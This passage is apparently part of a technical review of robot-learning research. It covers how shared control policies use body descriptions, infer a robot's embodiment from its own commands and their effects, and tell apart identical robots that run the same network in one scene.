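|---|---|---|---|---|
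| Raibo2, one hind leg fixed | 0.153 | failed | 0.611 | 0.256 |
| Raibo1, one hind leg removed | 0.484 | 0.428 | failed | failed |
| Hound | 0.244 | 0.499 | 1.298 | failed |
| Laikago | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.840 | 0.131 |

PolyMorph was the only method that never failed. All four methods receive some description of the body, though, so we can't tell from the table what a description adds. The comparison with the flat list suggests that the description's arrangement matters, but the flat-list version drops both the separate tokens and the mask, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. MetaMorph and URMA also lack PolyMorph's recurrent summary of the robot's history, which may explain part of the difference in results.

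An older result is a reason not to credit the mask too quickly. In *My Body is a Cage* (2020), Kurin, Igl and colleagues examined networks whose connections copied the robot's limbs, so information could pass only between neighbouring parts. They found that a transformer without those restrictions did better. This doesn't show that information about the body is useless as an input, since a network can receive a complete description and still let every joint exchange information with every other.

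Oh and colleagues also ran PolyMorph on real robots over a 50-metre outdoor route. A Raibo1 with one leg disabled, which was not one of the legs disabled in training, completed the route in 7 of 10 trials. It failed the others when its swinging foot caught on branches or raised edges. They conclude that the method is reliable only within the range of bodies covered by training. In simulation, PolyMorph could control a 70-kilogram quadruped and a 2.5-kilogram one after training on quadrupeds of 11 to 52 kilograms, although the small one followed commands less precisely. Changes in the number and arrangement of limbs were harder to handle.

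### Training on hundreds of thousands of bodies

Fan and colleagues address the shortage of bodies with a program that varies the joints, link shapes, motor properties and appearance of simulated arms. Of the candidates, 84.4% collide with themselves and 97.5% of the rest can't reach a set of representative grasps, so only about four in a thousand are usable. The paper's title refers to one million manipulators, but the corpus contains 1,029,605 trajectories on 800,196 arms. With so many bodies, the descriptions no longer form a few separate clusters, and memorizing a response for each body would be hard.

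The network receives the robot's description as a graph with a node for each joint and fingertip. Each node contains the joint's type and current position. The number of steps between two nodes in the graph affects how strongly the network relates them. The network outputs a movement for each node in the same order, so each command matches the joint it controls.

The graph also gives each joint's location and axis in every camera's coordinates, which the software computes from the arm's geometry and the known camera positions. With a list of link lengths, the network would have to work out where the elbow is relative to a shelf, whereas the graph locates the elbow in the coordinates of the camera that shows the shelf. A fingertip conversion like Cloak's doesn't match the elbow, so it doesn't use this information.

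The policy sometimes adapted its strategy to the arm. When an object lay at the edge of the short Lite6 arm's reach, the gripper approached from the side at about 20° to the table. An OpenYAM arm, which reaches further, approached from above to pick up an object at the same distance. These are individual examples, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often the strategy changed.

On new simulated arms, training without the graph had lowered success by only 5.1 percentage points. Reducing the variety of bodies lowered it more, by 6.5 points with half of them and by 26.8 with an eighth. Fewer bodies also meant fewer demonstrations, so variety may not explain the whole drop. The new arms came from the same generator as the training arms, and the camera images and joint readings may be enough for the network to place an arm within a familiar range.

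The graph seems to matter much more for an unusual arm. Fan and colleagues ran 20 pick-and-place trials on each of two real arms that were not in the training data. The Franka resembles many of the simulated arms. The OpenYAM is shorter than almost 99% of them and lighter than about 96%, and its gripper was also new.

| Policy | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| With the graph | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
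| Same training data, no graph | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, trained on each arm | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The difference between 13 and 0 on the OpenYAM is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between 14 and 11 on the Franka easily could be. The policy without the graph scored 57.9% in simulation, exactly 5.1 points below the full policy, so it is probably the same network as in the earlier ablation. If so, removing the graph had a small effect on typical bodies and a very large one on a body at the edge of the training range.

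It's less clear which part of the graph made the difference. Removing the graph takes away both the arm's structure and the gripper's exact location in each camera's coordinates. As in the Mirage experiments, a policy may need that location just to judge the distance to an object. Testing a version that receives the gripper's location but no other joints would help separate the two explanations.

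### Missing and false labels

Fan and colleagues' policy and H-Zero were both retrained without their robot descriptions. The effect of removing a robot's name is harder to test, because other parts of the system may also depend on which robot it is. *DyPES-VLA* gives its text about the robot to the vision-language model, but a separate action head with specialised parts for each embodiment produces the commands in the robot's native format. If such a system worked just as well without the text, the action head would still distinguish the robots, so the result wouldn't show that a shared policy can do without information about its body.

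*TTT-VLA* (2026) compared π0.5 with and without learned prompts. The model was trained on Bridge recordings repainted to show nine robots, then tested on the WidowX, with software selecting the WidowX prompt. Learned prompts raised success from 22.8% to 28.5%. When the WidowX was the only robot, there were no robots to tell apart, but a learned prompt still raised success from 51.1% to 63.5%. Both are relative gains of about a quarter, so there is no sign that identifying the robot added anything.

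If the repainted robots share the original's gripper movements, the same output suits all nine, so we would expect only a small gain from naming the robot. A better test would use robots that look alike but need different commands.

Experiments that give a network the wrong robot's name are even rarer. The clearest case is CIALLO's codec, which reconstructed commands badly when given another robot's label, but it compresses recordings and doesn't control a robot. No experiment described here gave a trained policy the wrong name while it was controlling a robot. With Qwen-VLA, an experimenter could change only the robot's tag in the prompt and compare the first outputs. With GigaBrain-0.7, the experimenter would have to change the robot's ID and its projections separately to find out which of them the commands depend on.

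A finer test is to make the description slightly false, for example by adding 5% to an arm's stated length, then 10%, then 20%. If the network has learned how commands depend on length, its outputs should shift gradually. But if it uses the description only to identify the robot, small changes may have no effect until the description is closer to another robot's, when the outputs may jump. For H-Zero, this test could show whether the policy given the description had learned to use it only as a label for each of three robots.

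A description can also be wrong without anyone deliberately falsifying it. Oh and colleagues trained PolyMorph on robots with one of their four legs deleted, but on the real machines they left that leg attached and locked its joints. If the description matched the training versions, it omitted the leg's mass. The robots still completed all 20 trials in the configurations used for training, so the policy could tolerate an error of that size. A model file can also become inaccurate when a motor weakens or the robot picks up a heavy load, because the file describes the robot as its manufacturer designed it.

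## Working out the body from the effects of its own commands

A robot's movements can reveal a weak motor or a heavy load that isn't in its model file. A policy that receives both these movements and its own past commands can use that evidence without any change to its weights.

### How a shortfall leads to a better command

Suppose an arm always moves the same fraction of the distance commanded. If a command to move 2 centimetres moves it 1.5, the fraction is 0.75, so moving it 3 centimetres takes a command of 3 / 0.75 = 4 centimetres. Training on many arms can teach a network to give longer commands after a shortfall, because those commands reach the target. The network doesn't have to do the division as a separate step.

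The weights are the same for every arm, so the network has to keep track of the difference between arms somewhere else. A recurrent network uses an internal state *h*, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the latest observation *o* and the previous command *a*:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, h_t).$$

Two arms can start with identical internal states, but once the same command moves them different distances, their observations differ, and so do their internal states and later commands. A transformer can also adjust its commands to the arm by using stored records of past steps.

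The same shortfall in movement can have several causes. A weak motor might cut every movement by a quarter, while a load might pull the arm down by half a centimetre per step. Either would turn a commanded 2-centimetre rise into a rise of 1.5 centimetres. A command to descend 2 centimetres would tell them apart, because the weak arm would descend 1.5 centimetres and the loaded arm 2.5. A policy that only repeats the same lift can't distinguish the two causes, but it doesn't need to, because both affect that lift equally.

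The comparison also requires that the readings come from the robot that received the commands. If engineers connected the network to one arm's sensors and another arm's motors, the record would describe a body that doesn't exist.

### Training a separate estimator

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) train a separate network to make this inference for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. The first stage of their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, uses reinforcement learning to train a walking policy in simulation. During this stage, a small network compresses 17 values describing the robot and the ground into eight numbers, which the policy takes as input. The 17 values cover the robot's mass and the position of that mass, the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and terrain height.

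Nobody can supply those 17 facts on a real hillside, so in the second stage Kumar and colleagues train an estimator to output the same eight numbers from the last half-second of joint readings and commands. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator provides the correct answer at every moment. They explain that the joints' actual movement differs from the commanded movement in a way that depends on the hidden factors.

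In simulated tests under slightly more varied conditions than in training, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimator and 76.2% with the true values. Without the estimator, the same policy succeeded in 52.1%. A policy trained from the start without this information reached 62.4%, which shows that the walking policy had come to depend on the eight numbers.

With the estimator, the real A1 could carry up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate over five trials per condition, although training covered loads only up to 6 kilograms. Without the estimator, the robot rarely fell when carrying more than 8 kilograms, but it didn't move forward either.

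The eight numbers combine properties of the robot and the ground, and two different causes can produce the same numbers if they require the same gait. The numbers therefore don't amount to a description of the body. Kumar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the policy can choose the right action without identifying the cause. When they trained an estimator to recover the physical quantities themselves, success was only 56.5%.

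*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* still successfully estimates physical quantities, though for a shorter list of properties that belong to the robot alone. Its walking policy uses URMA, the architecture that reads a description of each joint. An estimator fills in the joint ranges, torque limits, resting positions and trunk mass from the last 20 steps (0.4 seconds), while the joint axes and other structural details stay fixed. The estimator learned from 147 million simulated steps on 36 variants of one robot, the Unitree Go2, while the policy's weights stayed frozen.

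The study compares this system with the same policy given the description of an unmodified Go2. Restricting a leg or adding a load makes that description false, so the comparison tests what happens when a policy's body description is no longer correct. The figures below are converted from normalised success rates, with ten trials per condition.

| Change to the real Go2 | Unmodified description | Estimated description |
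|---|---|---|
| Front right leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Front right leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 2.5-kilogram load | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 5-kilogram load | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With the leg at 10% of its range, the robot still failed seven times out of ten, despite the abstract's claim of stable walking with "a fully locked leg". In simulation, the policy did nearly as well with estimated values as with true ones over a wide range of changes. The altered body was the same in both cases, so the false description accounts for much of the failure.

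*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation* also tested a single network that maps the recent history to commands with no estimate in between. It generally did worse than the version with a separate estimator. But it appears to have received the same short history, so the result doesn't show how well such a network would do with a much longer one.

A more basic limitation of a separate estimator is that engineers must decide in advance what it estimates. If its outputs are joint range and trunk mass, it has no output for stilts or a missing shin.

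### LocoFormer: inference from a long memory

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, describes one policy trained without any list of properties to estimate. The policy receives its past observations and commands but no description of the robot. Reinforcement learning rewards it for following speed commands and penalises things like jerky movement and high torque.

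A program generated about 100,000 two-legged and four-legged robots for training, including wheeled versions of both. It varied their joints, joint order, masses, joint limits and control gains. None of the robots exactly matched the parameters of a commercial machine, and some test robots had features absent from the generated ones. For example, the Berkeley Humanoid has tilted axes at two of its hip joints, whereas the generated two-legged robots had at most one.

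In each training episode, the policy controls one robot for several trials and keeps its memory from one trial to the next. Training maximises the total reward over the whole episode, so an early fall can increase that total if the policy learns something from it that improves the later trials.

The memory uses a six-layer transformer that processes the history in segments of 128 steps. Each layer can use the current segment and the one before it, so six layers can carry information across six earlier segments. With the current segment, this covers 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second. When the robot is walking, the network can directly access only the most recent 255 steps, about 5 seconds, and older information reaches it through the layers.

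Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten robots it had not been trained on, each in 1,000 environments with rough terrain and strong random variation. The score, from 0 to 1, is the robot's average progress towards a randomly chosen goal. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, has its own column because it strongly affects the averages. The last column is calculated from the individual results.

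| Policy | Kinematics given? | Memory | All ten | TRON1 | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | No | Up to 896 steps | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| LocoFormer, 5 seconds of practice | No | Up to 896 steps | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Transformer with short memory | Yes | 64 steps | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| GRU | No | Recurrent | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Specialists | Trained on the test robot | Not stated | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

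A GRU, a recurrent network that compresses its past into a fixed-size internal state, scored far lower than LocoFormer after the same training. A policy's architecture therefore matters a great deal, even when the policy has some form of long memory.

Without a description of the robot's body, LocoFormer performed nearly as well as specialist policies trained on the test robot. This is strong evidence that a shared walking policy doesn't need engineers to supply the robot's kinematics, at least for robots of these general types.

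### What the comparison leaves open

LocoFormer's higher score, 0.96 against 0.78, doesn't show that a long memory is better than a description, because the two policies differ in both respects. LocoFormer has a long memory and no description, while the other transformer has a description and a memory of 64 steps, or about 1.3 seconds at the same control rate. Liu and colleagues report no policy with both a long memory and a description, and no transformer with neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

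If the specialists' score of 0.99 is roughly the ceiling, adding a description of the body to LocoFormer's long memory could raise its score by only about 0.03 without practice and 0.01 with it. The description might still matter in tasks that leave no time to practise, or where the first wrong movement breaks something.

The gap between the two policies also varies widely by robot. They scored within 0.02 of each other on the A1, the Spot quadruped and the G1 humanoid. TRON1 alone accounts for almost half of the difference in the averages, and TRON1, its wheeled version and the Berkeley Humanoid together account for about four fifths. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the short memory. Another possible cause is that these robots' descriptions looked unlike those in training. H-Zero's policy seems to have had trouble with unfamiliar descriptions.

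LocoFormer may also have received an unintended cue to the body. Its inputs and outputs use a fixed list of joint slots, long enough for most current legged robots, and software extracts the joints each robot has. Liu and colleagues don't say what fills the slots for missing joints. If they are filled with zeros, the zeros could reveal missing legs or ankles before the robot has moved. The network would then need memory only for what the slots don't show, such as masses, limb lengths and motor strength.

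An experimenter could check this by filling the empty slots with simulated readings that follow the commands as a real joint's would. The network could then detect a missing joint only by its lack of effect on the rest of the body.

The trials on real robots are less open to this objection, because in some of them the body changed while the robot was walking. When Liu and colleagues locked the wheels of a Go2-W, a four-legged robot with wheels, it switched from rolling to stepping, and it went back to rolling when they unlocked them. After they locked one knee of an ordinary Go2, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and walked within 2 to 3 seconds, although no training robot had three legs. The slots for these joints stayed in use, so a pattern of empty slots can't explain the changes in gait.

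Other changes took longer to handle. A robot with its lower legs cut off stepped on the spot until it began swinging its thighs widely. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the main text, but tens of seconds according to a figure caption. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell in its first trial and walked stably in its third. These trials show that the policy can handle such changes, but not how reliably, because Liu and colleagues don't report success rates for them.

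### Readable information and used information

Liu and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity by averaging the output of its second transformer layer over 4,096 simulated runs with four humanoid robots. The averages for the four robots were similar during the first second but had separated into four clusters by 5 seconds. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy builds "stable, embodiment-specific internal models".

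The clusters show that someone with access to the network could work out which humanoid it was driving, but not that the commands depend on that information. A heavier humanoid sways differently, so its joint readings differ, and a network that merely stored those readings would also produce separate clusters, even if they had no effect on its commands.

Recent studies show that vision-language-action models can contain readable information that has little effect on their behaviour. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In the simulated LIBERO-Object tasks, four models headed for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Yet in the two models they probed, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a simple linear predictor recovered the new target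 from their internal activity almost perfectly.

Changing the instruction did alter those models' action predictions at intermediate layers, but it rarely changed which object the robot went for. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the causal mechanism, and their experiment concerned instructions, not bodies. But even if a policy's internal activity identifies its robot perfectly, that information might similarly change the commands slightly without making them suit the robot.

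A predictor can appear to read something that it mostly infers from context, as Kim and colleagues found with the position of a drawer. The effect was even larger with a faucet. When they turned it and kept the robot still, the predicted angle changed by only about 2% of the true rotation for SmolVLA and 5% for OpenVLA. In a separate test, moving the robot to another starting pose reduced the readout's error from 38.8 to 30.7 millimetres, but the policy's successes fell from 106 to 52 out of 128. This shows that the readout's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing behaviour, though not that better readouts harm a policy, because the new pose also required different movements.

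LocoFormer has some evidence that these studies lack. Its score on TRON1 rose from 0.87 to 0.96 after 5 seconds of practice with no change to its weights, so its memory of the practice must have affected its commands. It is unclear whether the useful part of that memory concerned the robot's body, the terrain or the random variation in the simulation, and whether the clusters are related to the improvement.

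Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, offer a method that could settle this. They first fit a linear readout $\hat\xi = W^\top x + b$ to a model's internal activity *x*. They then make the smallest shift to *x* that moves the reading to a chosen value $\xi^*$:

$$u = (\xi^* - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

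The experimenter shifts the network's internal activity without changing its weights, then watches what the robot does. In one test, π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by the handle in 14% of 50 trials and by the rim in the rest. Shifting its internal activity raised the share of handle grasps to 74%, while changing the prompt raised it to 46%. So the shift changed the robot's behaviour as well as the reading of its internal activity.

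To apply this to LocoFormer, an experimenter could fit a readout that distinguishes two of the humanoids, such as the G1 and the H1, from the network's internal activity. While the policy drives a G1, the experimenter would shift that activity until the readout gives H1. They would then compare the next commands with those the network produces when it has the same current observation but a real H1 history. If the shift moves the commands towards the H1's, the policy uses the information about the body that the readout detects. A random shift of the same size would show how much of the change comes from disturbance alone.

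The experimenter would also have to shift the stored history, because otherwise the unaltered record might lead the network to identify the body as a G1 again at the next step. If the experimenter then stopped interfering, a policy that relies on the effects of its commands should gradually return to commands that suit the G1. If the intervention didn't change the commands, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network might keep the same information in another layer.

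### When the scene hides the controller

In RT-X, the scene could give clues about the robot's controller as well as its body. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) removed the clues about the controller by using six types of controller, each at four settings, on the same WidowX setup, so the camera image no longer showed whether a command specified a position or a velocity, or how firmly the arm would push.

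The researchers tested each policy on tasks for which it had no demonstrations with the controller in use. A policy that received the controller's type and settings as text succeeded in 12% of trials. One that received a model of how the controller responds, fitted to calibration movements, succeeded in 27%. The researchers' own policy, which received the text and three recordings of an expert using that controller on a different task, succeeded in 50%. With recordings of the same task instead, it succeeded in 75%.

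A model that predicts how the arm will respond to each command wasn't enough, because it doesn't supply the expert's strategy, which can change with the controller. With a soft controller, a person inserting a USB plug presses it against the port and slides it around until it fits. With a stiff controller, the plug would jam that way, so the person has to line it up first.

Some movements also reveal more about the body than others. When the recordings contained only movement through free space, success was 30% regardless of their length, compared with 50% when they focused on moments of contact. Free movement shows little about how an arm behaves when something pushes back. Similarly, lifting alone isn't enough to distinguish a weak motor from a load.

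The policy did not produce the recordings itself, so this isn't quite self-identification. The network also processes them only once, before the task starts, so its summary of them would stay the same if someone changed the controller halfway through. Still, the result shows that examples of commands and their effects can provide information about a robot that a correct label does not.

### Treating its own commands as evidence

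The experts in those recordings knew how their controller behaved, so the commands they chose are themselves evidence about it. If an expert presses the plug hard against the port, the controller is probably soft. If a policy presses hard because it wrongly guessed that the controller is soft, its command is not evidence that the guess was right. But the policy can mistake that command for an expert's and treat it as confirmation.

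*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is and picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice like one of the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

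The same thing can happen with a robot's body. Let *e* be the body, *a* the command and *o* what follows. For recordings of an expert who knew the body, the right calculation is

$$p(e \mid a, o) \propto p(e)\; p(a \mid e)\; p(o \mid e, a).$$

The middle term, *p(a | e)*, accounts for the fact that the expert chose a command to suit the body. If the policy chose the command without knowing the body, that term has to go:

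$$p(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(e)\; p(o \mid e, a).$$

The notation do(*a*) marks a command that the policy itself imposed. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

The two arms from earlier look identical but need opposite commands. We'll call them the plus arm and the minus arm. In this example, the demonstrators knew which arm they had and sent the right command 90% of the time, and a blurry camera shows the direction of movement correctly 70% of the time. The policy is connected to the minus arm. It sends +1 as a guess, and the camera shows the gripper moving away from the cup.

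The effect alone gives a 30% chance that this is the plus arm, so the policy should lean towards −1. But a network trained to predict the demonstrators' commands has also learned that the demonstrators sent +1 nine times as often on the plus arm as on the minus arm. It therefore compares 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 with 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and gives the plus arm a probability of 79%. It then sends +1 as its next command with a probability of about 74%, instead of the correct 34%.

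Repeating the command makes the error worse. Each further +1 multiplies the odds on the plus arm by 9, while an image of the gripper moving the wrong way multiplies them by only 3/7. The probability the policy assigns to the wrong arm can therefore keep rising even when every image shows the gripper moving the wrong way.

Clear observations limit the error. If the camera showed the direction correctly 99% of the time, one image of the gripper moving away would lower the probability of the plus arm to about 8%, even with the mistaken extra term. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that when observations reveal the hidden fact well enough, it makes little difference whether the model treats its own actions as evidence.

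They also ran a small simulation with a slot machine with five levers, one of which paid out more often than the others. The imitator learned from an expert who knew the best lever and chose it 60% of the time. The imitator settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs shown when it treated its own choices as evidence, but ended up mostly choosing the best lever in all three when it learned only from the payouts.

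A low loss in an imitation policy that receives its history may therefore mean that the policy identified the body from the demonstrators' commands, which it won't have when it acts alone. Neither more demonstrations nor a larger network removes this bias.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to have the learner act for itself during training, so that its history contains its own commands. At each step, an expert that knows the body gives the command it would have sent, and training raises the probability of that command. The learner's earlier commands then contain no hidden information from the expert, so the network learns to infer the body only from their effects. In the two-arm case, a learner that has just sent +1 to the minus arm sees the gripper move away, and the expert gives −1.

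Rapid Motor Adaptation does something similar. Kumar and colleagues train the estimator on walks in which the policy uses the estimator's own guesses, and pair those walks with the true values from the simulator, so that the estimator encounters stumbles as well as smooth walking. This also keeps the policy's commands from revealing the true values. A policy that received those values would adjust its gait to a heavy load, and the estimator could then infer the load from the commands. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation* trains its estimator on stored walks and doesn't appear to specify whether the policy that produced them had the true values. If it did, the estimator's accuracy on those walks may somewhat overstate how well it works, but the trials on the real Go2 would not have this problem.

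LocoFormer learns by reinforcement, so the commands in its training history are already its own, and there is no informed expert to imitate.

The remedy is much harder to apply to policies that learn from recorded demonstrations, as most vision-language-action models do. Once the learner sends a command that the demonstrator didn't, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that contains the learner's command doesn't help, because that recording may come from a different body. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem that needs further assumptions about the hidden fact.

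Leaving past commands out of the input doesn't fully avoid the delusion, since past images still show which way the arm went. It also removes the record a network needs to compare its commands with their effects.

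## Several robots running the same network in one scene

A policy can identify exactly what kind of arm it drives, how strong the motors are and how much the gripper is carrying, and still not have enough information to choose the right command. If two arms in the scene fit that description and the task gives them different jobs, the right command depends on which arm will receive it. A more detailed description doesn't help if it also fits both arms.

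### Lewis's two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, including these, but neither knows which of the two he is.

Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so learning a fact narrows down which world one lives in. The gods have already narrowed the possibilities to a single world. Since they both live in it, no further fact could tell either of them which god he is. Only one of them has the property of living on the tallest mountain, and he lacks the knowledge that he himself has it. Lewis calls such knowledge *de se* (about oneself). He argues that ordinary factual belief is a special case, in which a person ascribes to himself the property of living in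 a certain kind of world.

In *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, Torre and Weber likewise argue that objective information alone can't resolve a puzzle of this kind. They contrast it with Frege's puzzle, in which someone doesn't realise that two names refer to the same thing.

Lewis suggests that the gods' trouble might come from having an equally perfect view of every part of their world, so that neither can identify the perspective he views it from. He compares them with Perry's amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without finding out who or where he is. But he also sees the shelves in front of him, so if the books convince him that the only person with that view is Rudolf Lingens on the sixth floor, he learns both.

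### Two arms and one shared picture

Engineers could put two copies of a network in much the same position as the gods. Suppose two identical arms stand north and south of a table with a lidded box between them. Each copy drives one arm, and both receive the same picture from a ceiling camera, the same joint readings for both arms, and the same plan, in which the north arm holds the box while the south arm lifts the lid. The input can also include each arm's serial number, weight and state of wear, but nothing in it indicates which arm the copy drives.

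Each copy updates its internal state *h* and chooses its command *a* in the same way as the recurrent network in the previous section. With *i* (1 or 2) for the copy and *ξ* for any random numbers it uses,

$$h^i_t = f(h^i_{t-1}, o^i_t, a^i_{t-1}), \qquad a^i_t = \pi(o^i_t, h^i_t, \xi^i_t).$$

If the copies start in the same internal state, with the same previous command, and receive the same input and random numbers at every step, their first commands are the same. They then enter the second step with the same state and previous command, so their second commands are the same, as are all later ones. Visual feedback doesn't make the commands differ, because if the south arm is worn and lags behind, both copies receive the same picture of it lagging.

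Two copies with the same weights can therefore output different commands only if their starting states, inputs or random numbers differ.

Random numbers alone help a little. Suppose the policy chooses "lift" with probability *p* and "hold" otherwise, and each copy draws its own random numbers. The chance that the south arm lifts while the north arm holds is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter. If either arm can do either job, the chance of a workable split doubles to at most a half.

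### Three ways to break the tie

Mounting a camera on each arm gives each copy of the network a different picture, as long as the scene looks different from the two sides. The network can then learn that the arm nearer the lid's hinge should hold the box.

When the scene looks the same from both sides, the same command can be right for both arms. Suppose two identical arms face each other over a basket with a handle at each end, and both copies of the network output "forward 10 centimetres". Each controller measures "forward" from its own arm's base, so the arms move towards each other and each reaches a handle. Identical views are a problem if the arms must hand over a book instead, because one arm must give the book and the other must take it.

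Giving each copy of the network a different label breaks the tie. Listing both labels in the shared plan would not, because both copies would receive the same information, that there is a north arm and a south arm, which the picture already shows.

Engineers can also let the copies produce identical outputs and have each arm use a different part. If each of two arms has seven joints, each copy can output 14 numbers, which cover the movements of both arms. Software at the north arm uses the first seven and software at the south arm uses the last seven. The arms then do different jobs, although neither copy has any information about which arm it drives. If the network outputs only seven numbers, both arms get the same commands unless the software at each arm converts the numbers differently.

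### CHORUS: a prompt for each robot

In *CHORUS*, Doshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford ran copies of one VLA on teams of mobile robots. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a few dozen demonstrations of each task. For the two-robot tasks, one operator steered both robots, with a phone in each hand. Each training example contained only one robot's observations and commands. In use, the copies exchange no messages, and each receives its own robot's observations and a prompt that names the robot's model and role.

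Doshi and colleagues write that a shared policy "must be able to identify which robot it is currently controlling". They add that, with the prompt, the policy does not have to infer this from its observations. This leaves open whether it could. In the two-robot tasks, a Kinova worked with an ARX or a YAM, so the two robots differed in appearance, joints and camera views as well as in their prompts.

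They also trained a version with separate weights for each robot, so that neither set of weights had to distinguish between the robots. The two versions performed about equally well in ordinary trials, which suggests that sharing one set of weights between the robots did not hurt performance much.

The shared policy did better than the separate policy in a test of reacting to a teammate. A script controlled the YAM, which picked up a book and moved it left or right, while the Kinova ran the policy and had to follow the book and take it. The shared policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the separate policy in 9 of 20. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time. The separate policy typically failed by grasping too early, at the place where the book had usually been in training.

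Doshi and colleagues suggest that training on both robots' views of a handover leads the network to represent what the other robot is doing. The shared network also learned from more examples than either separate network, which could explain some of the gain. Only the Kinova ran the network, so the result doesn't show that two copies can keep to different roles.

A task with three robots is closer to the gods' case, because two of the robots were the same type, YAMs. The Kinova opened a door while the YAMs lifted a laundry basket. The YAMs then waited for the Kinova to move out of the way and carried the basket through. One YAM had no rear-facing camera and couldn't see when the doorway was clear, so it had to time its start from the other YAM's movements. The robots succeeded in nine of ten trials.

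The word "YAM" in a prompt doesn't distinguish one YAM from another, so the difference must come from the stated role or from the observations. Each robot started from the same position in every trial, so its view of the basket may have been enough to show which side it was on. Doshi and colleagues report no trials without the prompt, so the 90% doesn't show that the team needed the prompt.

Swapping the two YAMs' prompts would be a better test than removing the prompts. If each YAM then attempted the other's job, that would show that the prompt determines the roles, whereas if each kept to its own job, that would show that the view determines them.

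Even if the prompt does decide the roles, it applies to a particular machine because software delivers it to the copy of the network that drives that machine, as with Qwen-VLA's prompt. Doshi and colleagues mention that one computer can process several robots' queries in a batch. A "copy" is then one row in a table of inputs, and the software has to return each row's output to the robot whose images and prompt filled that row. If it put the left YAM's prompt in the right YAM's row, the right YAM would receive commands for the left YAM's role, to the extent that the network follows the prompt. Wiring therefore determines both which robot a prompt applies to and which robot a command moves. This does not settle whether a network that receives such a prompt has a belief about itself.

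### What a tag guarantees

Researchers who train teams of agents by reinforcement learning often give all the agents the same weights and add a tag to each agent's observations. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) call this tagging "agent indication" and prove a general result about it in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose that no observation one agent can receive is ever available to another. Every observation *ω* then reveals which agent received it. Call that agent *i(ω)*. A single policy can reproduce all the separate ones by looking up the agent and following that agent's policy:

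$$\pi(a \mid \omega) = \pi_{i(\omega)}(a \mid \omega).$$

If the agents' observations overlap, engineers can attach each agent's number to its observations, so that *ω* becomes *(ω, i)*. No two agents then share an observation, and the result applies.

Terry and colleagues describe this as a proof that agent indication allows convergence to optimal policies. The argument shows that a suitable single policy exists, but not that training will find it or that a network of a given size can represent it. It also assumes an optimal policy for each agent, although in a team the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do.

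*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos et al., 2021) found that sharing all weights can harm learning in some environments, so its method shares weights only among agents with similar abilities and goals. *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) reports that simple sharing makes it hard for agents with different identities or tasks to learn sufficiently different strategies. Its method assigns each type of agent its own region of the shared network.

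A tag isn't always necessary, either. Terry and colleagues tested Entombed Cooperative, an Atari game in which two identical characters move down the screen and both agents receive the same picture. Of the ten best training configurations, six used no tag. The best one used a tag and scored 6.3, but the next five had none and scored between 5.3 and 5.8. An untagged policy that receives only this picture must give both characters the same probabilities for every move, which may matter little when both have to go the same way. The evidence is weak because the configurations also differed in other settings. In Prospector, where some agents dig for gold and others bank it, all ten of the best configurations used a tag.

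### Carrying a table with different bodies

*One Policy, Many Bodies* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy, MorphHOI, to control every humanoid in a simulated team that carries a table to a target. The 320 training bodies vary in height, proportions, mass and joints. In the first stage of training, all members of a team have identical bodies, so a body description can't distinguish them.

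Each agent still receives different input, because the software expresses everything relative to that agent's own position and heading. If two agents stand on opposite sides of the table, the target may be ahead of one and behind the other, so the same weights can make one walk forwards and the other backwards. The software also divides the gripping points among the team and gives each agent its share.

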